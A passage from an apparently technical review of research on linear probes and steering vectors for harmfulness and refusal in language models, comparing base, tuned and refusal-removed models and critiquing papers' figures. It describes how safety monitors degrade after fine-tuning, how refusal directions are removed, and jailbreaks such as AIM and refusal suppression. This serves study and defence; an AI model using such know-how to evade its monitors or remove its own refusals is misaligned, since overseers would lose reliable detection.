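| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal-removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 0.987, 84% | 0.988, 83% | 0.981, 72% |
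| Qwen3.5 (0.8 billion) | 0.987, 84% | 0.979, 79% | 0.974, 75% |
| Llama-3.2 (1 billion) | 0.980, 82% | 0.988, 86% | 0.991, 89% |
| Gemma-3 (1 billion) | 0.970, 71% | 0.981, 77% | 0.980, 74% |

The average AUROC over the 12 models is 0.982.

Refusal-removed models have nearly the same AUROC as their tuned counterparts. The largest gap is 0.007 with the method in the table and 0.014 with the mean difference, both in Qwen2.5. Llorente-Saguer states that the gap stays within 0.003, which the detailed results don't quite support. That figure does fit a related comparison, in which the tuned model's direction scores the refusal-removed model's activations almost as well as that model's own direction does. Qwen2.5's detection rate seems to fall more than its AUROC, from 83% to 72%, but the 95% intervals are wide (71% to 89% and 46% to 84%).

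Comparing models at different layers can also make tuning appear to have an effect. In Qwen3.5, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.987 at layer 10 of the base model and 0.964 at layer 22 of the tuned one. Llorente-Saguer chose each layer using a small validation set. At layer 10, the tuned model also reaches 0.987.

The direction works about as well in the base and refusal-removed models as in the instruction-tuned ones. This fits Jiang and colleagues' theory and is evidence against extending the answer-basin hypothesis to refusal.

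A less interesting explanation is that the probes respond to wording, which is the same whichever version reads the prompt. Differences between datasets let probes succeed even in a barely trained Olmo 3. Llorente-Saguer's prompts also come from different datasets, and even a random direction had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74, depending on the model. (This counts a direction as successful whichever way round it separates the classes, so chance is slightly above 0.5.)

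The test set includes 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound harmful. These should be harder to distinguish from harmful prompts than ordinary instructions are, but the probes distinguished them more easily. On harmful prompts from one unseen dataset, HarmBench, the probes had an AUROC of 0.979 against XSTest and 0.961 against ordinary instructions. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier, showed the expected pattern, with 0.816 against XSTest and 0.990 against ordinary instructions. The probes may have done better on XSTest because they partly detect the form of the prompt, since most XSTest prompts are questions and most of the harmful prompts are commands. Pairs of prompts that differ only in harmfulness would better test whether recognition of harmfulness survives.

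### How far post-training rotates the harm direction

A probe refitted to each version of a model can work equally well in all of them even if the concept's direction has moved. To see how far it moved, Llorente-Saguer measured the angle between the mean-difference directions of the base and tuned models, then applied the base direction to the tuned model.

| Family | Angle, base to tuned | AUROC of base direction in tuned model | Detection at 1% false alarms, base direction | Detection at 1% false alarms, tuned model's own direction |
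|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

In the first three families, the base direction loses at most 0.010 AUROC, but in Gemma-3 it detects fewer than a quarter as many harmful prompts as the tuned model's own direction. Much of this loss does not show in the AUROC of 0.922. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with the same spread, that AUROC would correspond to a detection rate of about 37%. The actual rate is lower, so some harmless prompts must score unusually high along the base direction. The reverse transfer also fails, with the tuned direction detecting only 17.9% of harmful prompts in the base model.

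Removing refusals affected the probes less. The tuned direction lost at most 0.003 AUROC in the refusal-removed models, including Gemma-3. But removing refusals still rotated the direction by 11 to 42 degrees. The largest rotation, in Llama-3.2, was slightly more than all of post-training caused. The edit is supposed to remove a single direction from the weights, so either it changed more than intended or the angle is sensitive to small changes. A useful baseline would be the angle between two directions fitted to different prompts in the same model.

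In both Llama comparisons, the directions rotated by about 40 degrees and the AUROC barely changed. In Gemma-3, a 73-degree rotation coincided with a real failure, but that is a single case, and it is unclear why Gemma-3 differs.

Most of these models are also very small. Llorente-Saguer repeated the test on Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, where the angle between base and tuned directions stayed between 16 and 18 degrees. In the tuned models, the base direction's AUROC was within 0.008 of that of the model's own direction, though its detection rate was 9.4 points lower in the 4-billion-parameter model. But Qwen was already one of the stable families. Testing a larger Gemma-3 would be more informative, because the 1-billion-parameter results can't show whether the rotation occurs across the family or only at that size.

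Some differences between model families appear in every version. In all three versions of Qwen2.5, the mean-difference probe's AUROC fell below 0.80 in layers 2 to 20 of 24. In the other three families, it stayed above 0.92 from the early layers onward. Someone who compared only tuned models at a fixed middle layer could attribute Qwen2.5's low AUROC to safety tuning, although the base model has it too.

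### Pooling and the missing chat template

These results use bare prompts and maximum pooling, which keeps each dimension's highest value across the tokens. Directions taken from the last token of the chat template, where Arditi and colleagues had fitted their refusal direction, lay about 73 degrees from the maximum-pooled ones.

To find out whether the two kinds of direction carry the same information, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction d, scaled to length 1, from every activation x,

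x becomes x − (x·d) d

and refitted the probes. Probes at the last token lost between 0.19 and 0.40 AUROC. Probes on maximum-pooled bare prompts lost at most 0.010. (The drop in Llama-3.2 is uncertain. The paper gives AUROCs of 0.601 and 0.813 after what appears to be the same procedure.) Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction that suits one way of reading the activations, which may not be the feature the model itself uses.

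This result is weaker evidence for separate recognition and refusal mechanisms than it appears. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension across tokens, so the pooled vector may not match any activation the model computes. Removing a direction from that vector is different from removing it at each token before pooling. The refusal-removed models are better evidence for the separation because editing their weights changes the activations at every token.

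The bare prompts also put tuned models at a disadvantage. When Llorente-Saguer read the last token, adding the chat template raised the four tuned models' average detection rate from 69.3% to 90.8%. Base and tuned models look about equally good at recognising harm on bare prompts, but the tuned model's harm signal is much easier to read in conversation, where the template is always present. Part of this gain may come from the decision to refuse, which a probe on the template tokens would also pick up.

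### Answers that tuned models withhold

The harmfulness of a request is a yes-or-no property, but Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied whether post-training also preserves more detailed information that a tuned model declines to give. When asked for numerical estimates on sensitive subjects, such as controversial statistics about countries and occupations, two Gemma-2 models and one Yi model usually refused. The researchers therefore used prompts that get around refusals to find out what each model would have answered.

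They trained linear probes on the base versions, which answer such questions directly. The probes learned to predict the base model's estimate from its activations on a neutral sentence that only named the country or occupation. They then applied these probes to the tuned model's activations. On many questions, the probes predicted the answers the tuned model withheld about as well as probes trained on the tuned model itself. The base-trained probes did considerably worse on others, especially those about political figures and invented names, though in many of these cases the probes trained on the tuned model also did poorly.

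Like the results on truthfulness, this suggests that post-training can suppress an answer without erasing the information behind it. The estimates may be inaccurate, because the probes predict a model's output and the questions often have no reliable answer. The probes may also work without the model storing the withheld estimate itself. If both versions base their estimates on something harmless, such as a country's wealth, a probe that detects wealth would predict the answers in both.

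### Matched statements and internal consistency

Polarity studies compare statements with their negations to address the problem of wording. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) used pairs of statements, one harmful and one safe. In one dataset, the statements in each pair differ only by the word "not". About half of the harmful statements and about half of the safe ones contain it, so the word alone doesn't reveal which are harmful.

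Their probe uses contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It reads each statement once with "Yes" added and once with "No", and gives them scores p_yes and p_no between 0 and 1. Training minimises

(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term makes the two scores add up to 1. The second stops the probe from satisfying this by giving 0.5 to everything.

The researchers then check whether the scores for a safe statement and its harmful counterpart contradict each other. Their contradiction index is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If the "Yes" versions score 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and the "No" versions score the remainders, 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index is 0.77, because the probe scores both statements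 as true. A second measure, polar consistency, compares the score for affirming one statement with the score for denying its opposite. It is 0 when the two match exactly.

Across 16 models, the instruction-tuned ones tended to separate harmful from safe statements more accurately, with fewer contradictions and less variation between layers. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's beliefs more coherent. Detection in Llorente-Saguer's models was about equally good before and after tuning, but it was already near the maximum, which left little room for improvement. Sadiekh and colleagues' statements are much harder to separate. Even in the larger models, accuracy reached 75% at only 28% of the layers.

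The conclusion is broader than the evidence. The larger models include three base versions and four tuned ones, one of which is Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Some of the smaller tuned models were trained specifically on hate speech. Training a model to classify harmful text should help it separate harmful statements, regardless of the effect of ordinary instruction tuning. Polar consistency is also close to 0 when the probe scores every statement about the same, so a lower value doesn't prove that a model has become more coherent.

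In a control test, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average in the larger models. Switching between negated and freely rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. This supports both measures, because it shows that the probe's scores depend on the meaning of the negation, at least in larger models.

### Scanning a model for altered safety training

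If safety tuning leaves a recognisable mark on activations, a scanner should be able to detect tampering without asking the model anything dangerous. Messenger (2026) built such a scanner in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* and tested it on 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters: seven standard chat models, two base models, two refusal-removed models, and three "uncensored" models that people had fine-tuned to comply.

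The scanner uses 16 pairs of requests with similar wording, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It fits a mean-difference direction at the last token and computes

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

It does the same for two related concepts, prompt injection and requests that a model should refuse. A model passes if its lowest separation is above 3.5. If its lowest separation is below 2, the scanner reports that it found no safety training.

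Messenger set the thresholds on 13 models and tested the scanner on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 14 models. The scanner classified 10 correctly (71%). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 88%. The separation for harmful content correlated at −0.55 with how often a model complied with 20 harmful requests, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was −0.42, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

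The scanner missed DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B that had a separation of 5.45 and kept its original direction but complied with 97% of the harmful requests. It also flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct, a standard chat model with a separation of only 1.39. Nobody had tampered with that model, but it complied with 95% of the requests, so the warning was right about its behaviour.

The two refusal-removed models also differed from each other. Llama-3.1-8B had a separation of 3.33, below the passing threshold, and its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the original, an angle of about 73 degrees. Gemma-2-9B had a separation of 4.54 and a similarity of 0.84, or about 33 degrees. Messenger says that comparing directions with a clean copy detects the change in Gemma, but Gemma passes the scanner's similarity test, which accepts any value above 0.8. The comparison could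 detect the change only if Gemma failed the other test, which limits how much the separation may change.

### Do different metrics explain the conflict?

The most obvious difference between Messenger's scanner and Llorente-Saguer's probes is that the scanner classifies whole models, while the probes classify prompts. This may explain why the scanner has a 71% success rate while the probes are near-perfect. If a model still recognises harm almost perfectly after its refusals are removed, then measuring how well it recognises harm can't show that they were removed. Llorente-Saguer's results would therefore lead us to expect the scanner's mistake on DarkIdol.

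The two measures also have different scales. If scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, a separation of s corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), the formula from the worked example in the first section.

| Model | Separation | Implied AUROC | Implied detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkIdol | 5.45 | above 0.999 | above 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, refusal-removed | 4.54 | 0.999 | 99% |
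| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal-removed | 3.33 | 0.99 | 84% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.39 | 0.84 | 17% |
| Models without safety training | 0.5 to 1.4 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 3% to 18% |

The refusal-removed Llama fails the scanner's test even though its separation corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99, the measure Llorente-Saguer uses. A fall in separation from 6 to 3.3 looks large on Messenger's scale but would barely change the AUROC. For refusal-removed models, the different units and the different question therefore explain most of the conflict.

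They don't explain the last row, which includes the base models and two uncensored models from the Dolphin series. Even after conversion, Messenger's base models have an AUROC of at most 0.84, while Llorente-Saguer's reach 0.970 to 0.987. Messenger also fits the direction and measures the separation on the same 16 pairs, which tends to inflate the result, so the true gap is probably larger. Messenger and Llorente-Saguer disagree about whether a base model separates harmful from harmless requests well, and about whether safety training creates that separation, as Messenger claims.

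Two differences in method could be responsible. Messenger's pairs share most of their words, whereas Llorente-Saguer's probes can use differences between datasets. Messenger also reads only the last token, which in the explosives example is the same for both requests, while Llorente-Saguer's maximum pooling can pick up a word like "explosive" directly. Both differences would make detection easier for Llorente-Saguer, especially in base models, where there is no particular reason for information about harm to collect at the last token. But the base models also differ in size. Messenger tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the only base Llama that Llorente-Saguer tested has 1 billion. Running both sets of prompts through the same models, with both kinds of pooling, would settle the question with little compute.

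### Why released versions can't isolate safety tuning

A base model and its released chat version differ by every stage of post-training, and any of those stages could have caused the 73-degree rotation in Gemma-3's harm direction. Llorente-Saguer calls the rotation an effect of alignment, which is reasonable only if "alignment" covers everything a developer does after pretraining. The same caveat applies to Du and colleagues' refusal directions, which may differ between base and tuned models partly because only the tuned models were trained to begin a reply where the chat template ends.

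Intermediate versions help only if they come from the same training run, unlike the SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Du and colleagues compared.

Comparing a model with its refusal-removed version comes closest to changing only one thing. Even so, Messenger's two refusal-removed models differed markedly in how the edit changed their activations, although their publishers describe both as "abliterated". Llorente-Saguer's four all come from one publisher, which makes them more comparable with one another but less representative. A model that had refusal removed after training may also differ from one that never learned to refuse. To test this, researchers have to fine-tune models themselves, starting from the same model and changing one part of the training data at a time.

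## Fine-tuning experiments: do old probes and vectors still work?

To test how a particular kind of training affects a direction, a researcher can fit the direction, fine-tune the model and test the same direction again. Fitting a new probe to the tuned model helps to interpret the result. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the concept's direction has changed. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer read the concept from the tuned model. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add to their output. QLoRA does the same but compresses the frozen weights to save memory.

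### Frozen probes after an update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested frozen probes on models updated with LoRA and QLoRA. The probes lost accuracy, but refitting them to the updated models recovered most of it. The updated models therefore usually still represented the concepts, but along different directions, as happens between released base and tuned models. Independently trained safety updates caused similar losses, so a single unusual training run is unlikely to be the explanation. Probes that read the model's reply lost at least as much accuracy as those that read the end of the prompt.

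The damage also depended on what the update taught. Tuning on privacy did the most harm to probes for privacy and personal data, but safety updates left the probe for refusal and compliance comparatively stable. Training on a subject therefore does not always damage the probe for that subject.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests anchored probes, which may keep working better than standard probes when a model is updated. An anchored probe reads how similar an activation is to the activations for a fixed set of reference texts, rather than the activation itself. If an update rotated the whole activation space, these similarities would stay the same. After the researchers tuned Qwen models on refusal data, anchored probes that don't depend on a single layer degraded less than standard probes.

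Whether an old probe still works also depends on which token it is applied to. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of models from six families, using probes for the authorship of a text. Probes trained on one version and applied to the other still worked on the tokens of the text itself, but only partly transferred at the last position, where the model forms its answer. There, the gap between the classes was at best about 2.0 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.92 if scores are normally distributed, and it was near zero for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper texts. If harmfulness behaves like authorship, a probe applied to the user's request should survive fine-tuning better than one applied to the end of the chat template.

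### Detection without control

A tuned model could also keep the signal that a probe detects but stop using it. An independent researcher studied this in two linked experiments in 2026, neither of which has been peer reviewed. The first, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, tested directions for refusal and sycophancy by detection, steering and silencing. Silencing sets an activation's component along the direction to zero, as Llorente-Saguer did before refitting probes.

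Successful steering shows that pushing along a direction can change behaviour, but a strong push along a merely correlated direction might do the same. If silencing a direction, by removing its component, changes behaviour, that is better evidence that the model was using it. The table shows whether silencing reduced the behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Layer | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
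|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 18 | No, refusals rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 12 | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, refusal | 14 | No | Not at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The researcher states that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 and could steer it. That can't be right for Mistral's mean-difference direction, which has an AUROC of 0.49 in the same results. The researcher also claims to cover four model families but lists results from only three.

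The proposed explanation is a confound, such as formality or sentence length, that varies a lot within each class and also differs between the classes. The mean difference then contains both the concept and the confound, and silencing may remove mostly the confound. To check for this, the researcher removed the direction along which examples of the same class vary most and refitted the mean difference. The proposed rule is to keep the old direction if its cosine similarity with the new one is at least 0.80, and otherwise to use the new one.

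In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the mean difference is (2, 1) and examples vary most along the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, 1), whose cosine similarity with (2, 1) is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so the rule would switch.

The measured similarity was 0.12 in Mistral, 0.54 in Gemma-2, at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3 and 1.00 for sycophancy. In Gemma-2, removing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas removing the original direction had raised them by 3. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar in Gemma-3, where most of the mean difference seemed to carry no information about the concept.

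The last step of the procedure is to silence the chosen direction and raise an alarm if the 95% interval for the change in behaviour includes zero. In 22 test cases, the procedure found all 17 directions that worked and raised an alarm in the other five. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researcher chose the threshold on the same data, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices. The procedure also ends by running the test whose result the cosine is meant to predict, so the 22 cases show only that the rule chose well between two candidates. An alarm means only that the chosen direction failed, but the researcher takes it to mean that no linear direction at that layer would work.

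The researcher also has doubts, mainly about whether the threshold would apply to other concepts. Later layers might also restore what silencing a direction removes, so the model could depend on that direction and still show no change in the test.

Zero may also be the wrong value for the component. According to *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct do not centre near zero along the refusal direction. Suppose harmful requests average 1 along a direction and harmless ones average −5. Setting the component to zero moves a typical harmful request only a sixth of the way to the harmless average, so the model may still refuse even if it relies on this direction. Setting the component to the harmless average would be a fairer test.

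The companion experiment, *Fine-Tuning Silently Breaks Linear Safety Monitors*, more directly addresses whether old probes still work. In the write-up of the first experiment, the researcher mentions only that the same split between detection and silencing appeared under fine-tuning, and gives no models, training data or effect sizes. This result is a reason to run the test on other models, but it is too little evidence to estimate how common the problem is.

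*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* is the closest independent work, but it doesn't replicate the companion's claim. Its frozen probes became less accurate, which an operator could discover with a labelled test set. The companion's claim is about probes that still look accurate, where only an intervention would reveal the fault. This fault matters less for a monitor that only raises alarms, which can work without reading anything the model uses as long as the correlation holds on new data. It matters more for a system that suppresses a behaviour by removing a direction, because that works only if the model uses the direction.

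### Old steering after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested whether steering fitted before fine-tuning still works afterwards. They made chat versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B safer with either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or one of three steering methods, using the same number of training examples. The steering methods were contrastive activation addition, inference-time intervention and flow-based steering, which learns how to move activations instead of adding one fixed vector. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and applied the old steering without refitting it.

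The table gives averages over the three models. The first two pairs of columns show how often two jailbreaks succeeded. AIM asks the model to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression forbids it from using its usual refusal phrases. The last pair shows how often the models refused harmless requests.

| Method | AIM, before | AIM, after | Suppression, before | Suppression, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
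|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7% | 73.9% | 29.1% | 39.8% | 21.7% | 16.4% |
| Inference-time intervention | 40.9% | 73.5% | 28.9% | 39.1% | 20.3% | 16.4% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 28.1% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning made even the untreated models much easier to jailbreak, so each method is best compared with the first row. The old flow-based steering still reduced jailbreaks in the updated models. It lowered AIM's success rate by 10.3 points before fine-tuning and 13.3 after, but its benefit against refusal suppression shrank from 9.0 points to 3.6. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 7.6 points before fine-tuning and 13.9 after.

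After fine-tuning, DPO still lowered AIM's success by 29.9 points compared with the untreated models, down from 38.4 points before. AIM's success against the DPO models rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, but much of that rise also occurred without DPO. The other two steering methods had almost no effect even before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether their vectors still work afterward. Some of the runs used only one random seed.

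*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined whether safety occupies its own linear subspace and found that it does not. Protecting safety during fine-tuning by finding the part of the weights responsible for it and leaving that part unchanged would require such a subspace.

Guan and colleagues instead ran the fine-tuned models' conversations through a separate model, Qwen2.5-32B, and applied a probe to its activations. For the 14-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, blocking the replies that the probe flagged cut the average success rate of the two jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Changes to the monitored model can't make this probe outdated, because the model it reads stays the same. But the second model has to process every conversation, which gives up the main computational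 saving of probes.

None of these experiments separates the effects of supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. That would take one base model, tuned in each of the three ways on comparable data, and the same old directions tested in all three results. (Training a model against its own monitor is a different problem, addressed in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), since the model may learn to evade the probe.)

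### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Researchers often test probes on "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have one known, unusual property. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 of them, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others gave risky financial or bad medical advice, or kept a word secret in a guessing game, and one had been trained to express a love of cats.

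The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations for each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

The researchers measured this difference on unrelated text, yet when they added it to the organism's activations, the organism wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. They also gave the results to an automated agent, which identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even when it could ask the models 50 questions.

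Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's component along δ with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, so the constant signal had helped there. On ordinary text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if they had overfitted. In Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, but it also rose when they replaced other components.

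This explains why mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. Representing baking all the time raises the loss on text about other subjects, so the model does better if it represents baking only when the subject comes up. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added different amounts of web text. As few as 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000 the agents no longer reached a passing average. The added text also made models absorb the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its traces at the smallest ratio. The traces may therefore have weakened partly because the models learned less.

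Ordinary chat tuning covers many subjects, so it isn't useful for the model to represent any one of them all the time, and Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of this kind from it. When they measured both together, the effects of narrow training obscured those of chat tuning. The agents did about as well when they used the base model for comparison, even though the difference then included all of the chat tuning.

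A model organism may therefore be a poor guide to how well an old probe will work after ordinary chat tuning. Suppose narrow tuning adds the same δ to every activation. Each probe score w·h then changes by w·δ, so the ranking of texts and the AUROC stay the same, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can change. If all scores rise by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 1% false alarms will flag about 9% of harmless texts. Ordinary chat tuning might cause little of this shift but still rotate the concept's direction. Resetting the threshold would correct the shift, but a rotation would require refitting the probe.

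The traces can also make a probe look better than it is. A probe trained to distinguish a deceptive model organism from the honest model it was fine-tuned from might only detect the subject of the fine-tuning data. It would then be useless on a model that learned to deceive in some other way.

### Adversarial training and the refusal direction

Some training methods are meant to change how a model represents refusal. Adversarial training looks for the disturbance that most disrupts a model's good behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite it. Latent adversarial training applies the disturbance to the model's internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with disturbances to the residual stream at layer 4, and one trained with disturbances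 to the input token embeddings.

The researchers fitted a mean-difference refusal direction in each version and removed it at every layer and token while the model read 520 harmful requests. With its own direction removed, the original still refused 20% of the requests, the input-trained version 38% and the latent-trained version 17%. The 95% intervals for the original (17% to 24%) and the latent-trained version (14% to 20%) overlap, so this is weak evidence that latent training made the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction. In the latent-trained version, removing the original's direction prevented fewer refusals than removing the newly fitted one. The latent-trained version's direction was also the most effective one in the other two versions.

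Abbas and colleagues then applied singular value decomposition to the differences between harmful and harmless activations. This method finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the differences each accounts for. The first two directions accounted for 49% and 5% in the original model, 44% and 5% in the input-trained version, and 54% and 20% in the latent-trained version. The researchers conclude that latent training concentrates refusal so that a single vector captures it better, but most of the increase is in the second direction, which suggests that refusal became more two-dimensional. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and Abbas and colleagues caution that they may not hold in others.

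### Concept Concentration

*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Concept Concentration (COCA), which changes the fine-tuning data to try to make harmful and harmless requests easier to separate linearly. The researchers start with 10,000 harmful requests with refusals and 60,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. GPT-4o rewrites the responses into a fixed series of steps: reasoning about the request, listing the concepts in it, such as evading the police, checking whether any are unsafe, refusing to engage with those that are, and giving the final answer. The researchers then tune a base model on these responses, mainly with LoFiT, which learns vectors to shift the outputs of attention heads.

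Their theoretical case for the method is weak. The 2025 version states a theorem that any edit removing all information about harm from activations distorts them more than replacing them all with their average, which would erase everything else in them too. A simple example contradicts this. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variance 1, and harm depends only on the first, linearly or not. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes all information about harm with an average squared distortion of 1, while replacing both coordinates with their averages gives a distortion of 2. The proof wrongly treats an edited activation that is independent of harm as constant once we know whether the request is harmful. The later conference version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, still claims in its abstract that clean removal is infeasible in the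 general non-linear case.

A second result does not show that COCA gathers information about harm along one direction, because it assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. Under that assumption, the logistic-regression direction and the mean difference roughly coincide in any model, with or without COCA.

The experiments don't depend on these proofs. The table compares LoFiT trained on ordinary refusals with LoFiT trained on the rewritten data. The first pair of columns gives the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak. The second pair covers one of the six, which hides the request in a coding task. The third covers harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a separate dataset of jailbreaks written by language models.

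| Base model | Six attacks, ordinary | Six attacks, COCA | Code attack, ordinary | Code attack, COCA | WildJailbreak, ordinary | WildJailbreak, COCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 10.4% | 77.0% | 36.0% | 49.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.0% | 16.9% | 66.5% | 42.5% | 37.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.2% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 62.0% | 28.5% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32.5% | 11.7% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 52.4% | 20.1% |

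COCA helped in all four families, but their safety ranking depended on the test. With COCA, Gemma was the easiest to jailbreak on the six attacks and the hardest on WildJailbreak, while Llama was the reverse. These results therefore don't show that the method suits one architecture better than another. The models also didn't become safer just by refusing more. Qwen refused fewer harmless requests that sound harmful (21.2%, down from 32.8%), and Llama's scores on mathematics and coding stayed about the same.

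It is less clear that linear separation explains why COCA makes attacks less successful. The direct evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots of Llama's activations, in which harmful and harmless requests look further apart after COCA. Yang and colleagues don't report how well a linear probe separates the two before and after tuning. COCA also teaches the model to reason about a request before answering, which could help by itself. Using the same tuning method with another reasoning-based dataset lowered the average attack success rate to 17.1% in Llama and 18.6% in Qwen, so much of COCA's gain doesn't require its particular format. But naming the specific concept seems to matter, since attacks succeeded more often when the researchers replaced it with a stock phrase such as "violation of ethical guidelines".

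A better test of the theory would apply a fixed linear edit to a COCA-trained model. The researchers tried one such edit, affine concept editing, on Llama without COCA. It lowered attack success to 9.3%, but the edited model scored only 7.3% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 54.7% for the version tuned on ordinary refusals. If COCA separates harm from everything else, the same edit should damage a COCA-trained model's other abilities much less.

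### Probes in developers' own systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes as a first filter for misuse because they take little compute, and a language model then checks the cases the probe flags. Anthropic's probe uses activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the language model. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini use one middle layer, and its researchers focused on how probes handle a change in the input. An ordinary averaging probe trained on short texts missed 99% of attacks in long ones.

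Each of these probes was fitted to one model's activations, so a developer that updates the model has to test the probe again and probably refit it. Refitting should be easy for a company that already has the labelled data. Setting the threshold may be harder, because even a small rise in false alarms is too much for a filter that handles every conversation. Before replacing a probe, a developer could run it at its old threshold on the new model and publish the detection and false-alarm rates, to show how quickly its probes lose accuracy.

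Refitting helps less with directions that developers use to explain or change behaviour. *A necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A feature that became more active therefore didn't necessarily explain a change in behaviour, and its effect had to be measured again in the new model.

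## Comparisons across model families, sizes and architectures

A fine-tuning experiment tests one model before and after a change, whereas a survey compares models that different developers trained separately, fitting a new probe or steering vector in each. Surveys can show how much results vary between models and whether the differences are related to model size or family, but not what causes them. Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in architecture, pretraining data and post-training, so if a method works in Qwen and fails in Llama, any of these differences could be the reason.

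### The steering strength each model needs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted a mean-difference refusal direction in each of 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They added it at every token of one layer while the model answered 64 harmless requests, and counted the refusals. To make strengths comparable, they measured the push against the model's own activations:

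h becomes h + α m r

Here r is the direction scaled to length 1 and m is the model's median activation length on ordinary text, so α = 0.4 is a push 40% as long as a typical activation. The values of α tested were 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The "strength needed" in the table is the lowest value at which the model refused at least half of the harmless requests. The last three columns, from a separate sweep, give the highest refusal rate at any strength when the push was applied a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the layers.

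| Model | Harmful requests refused, no steering | Strength needed | Harmless requests refused at that strength | Highest rate, 25% depth | Highest rate, 50% depth | Highest rate, 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
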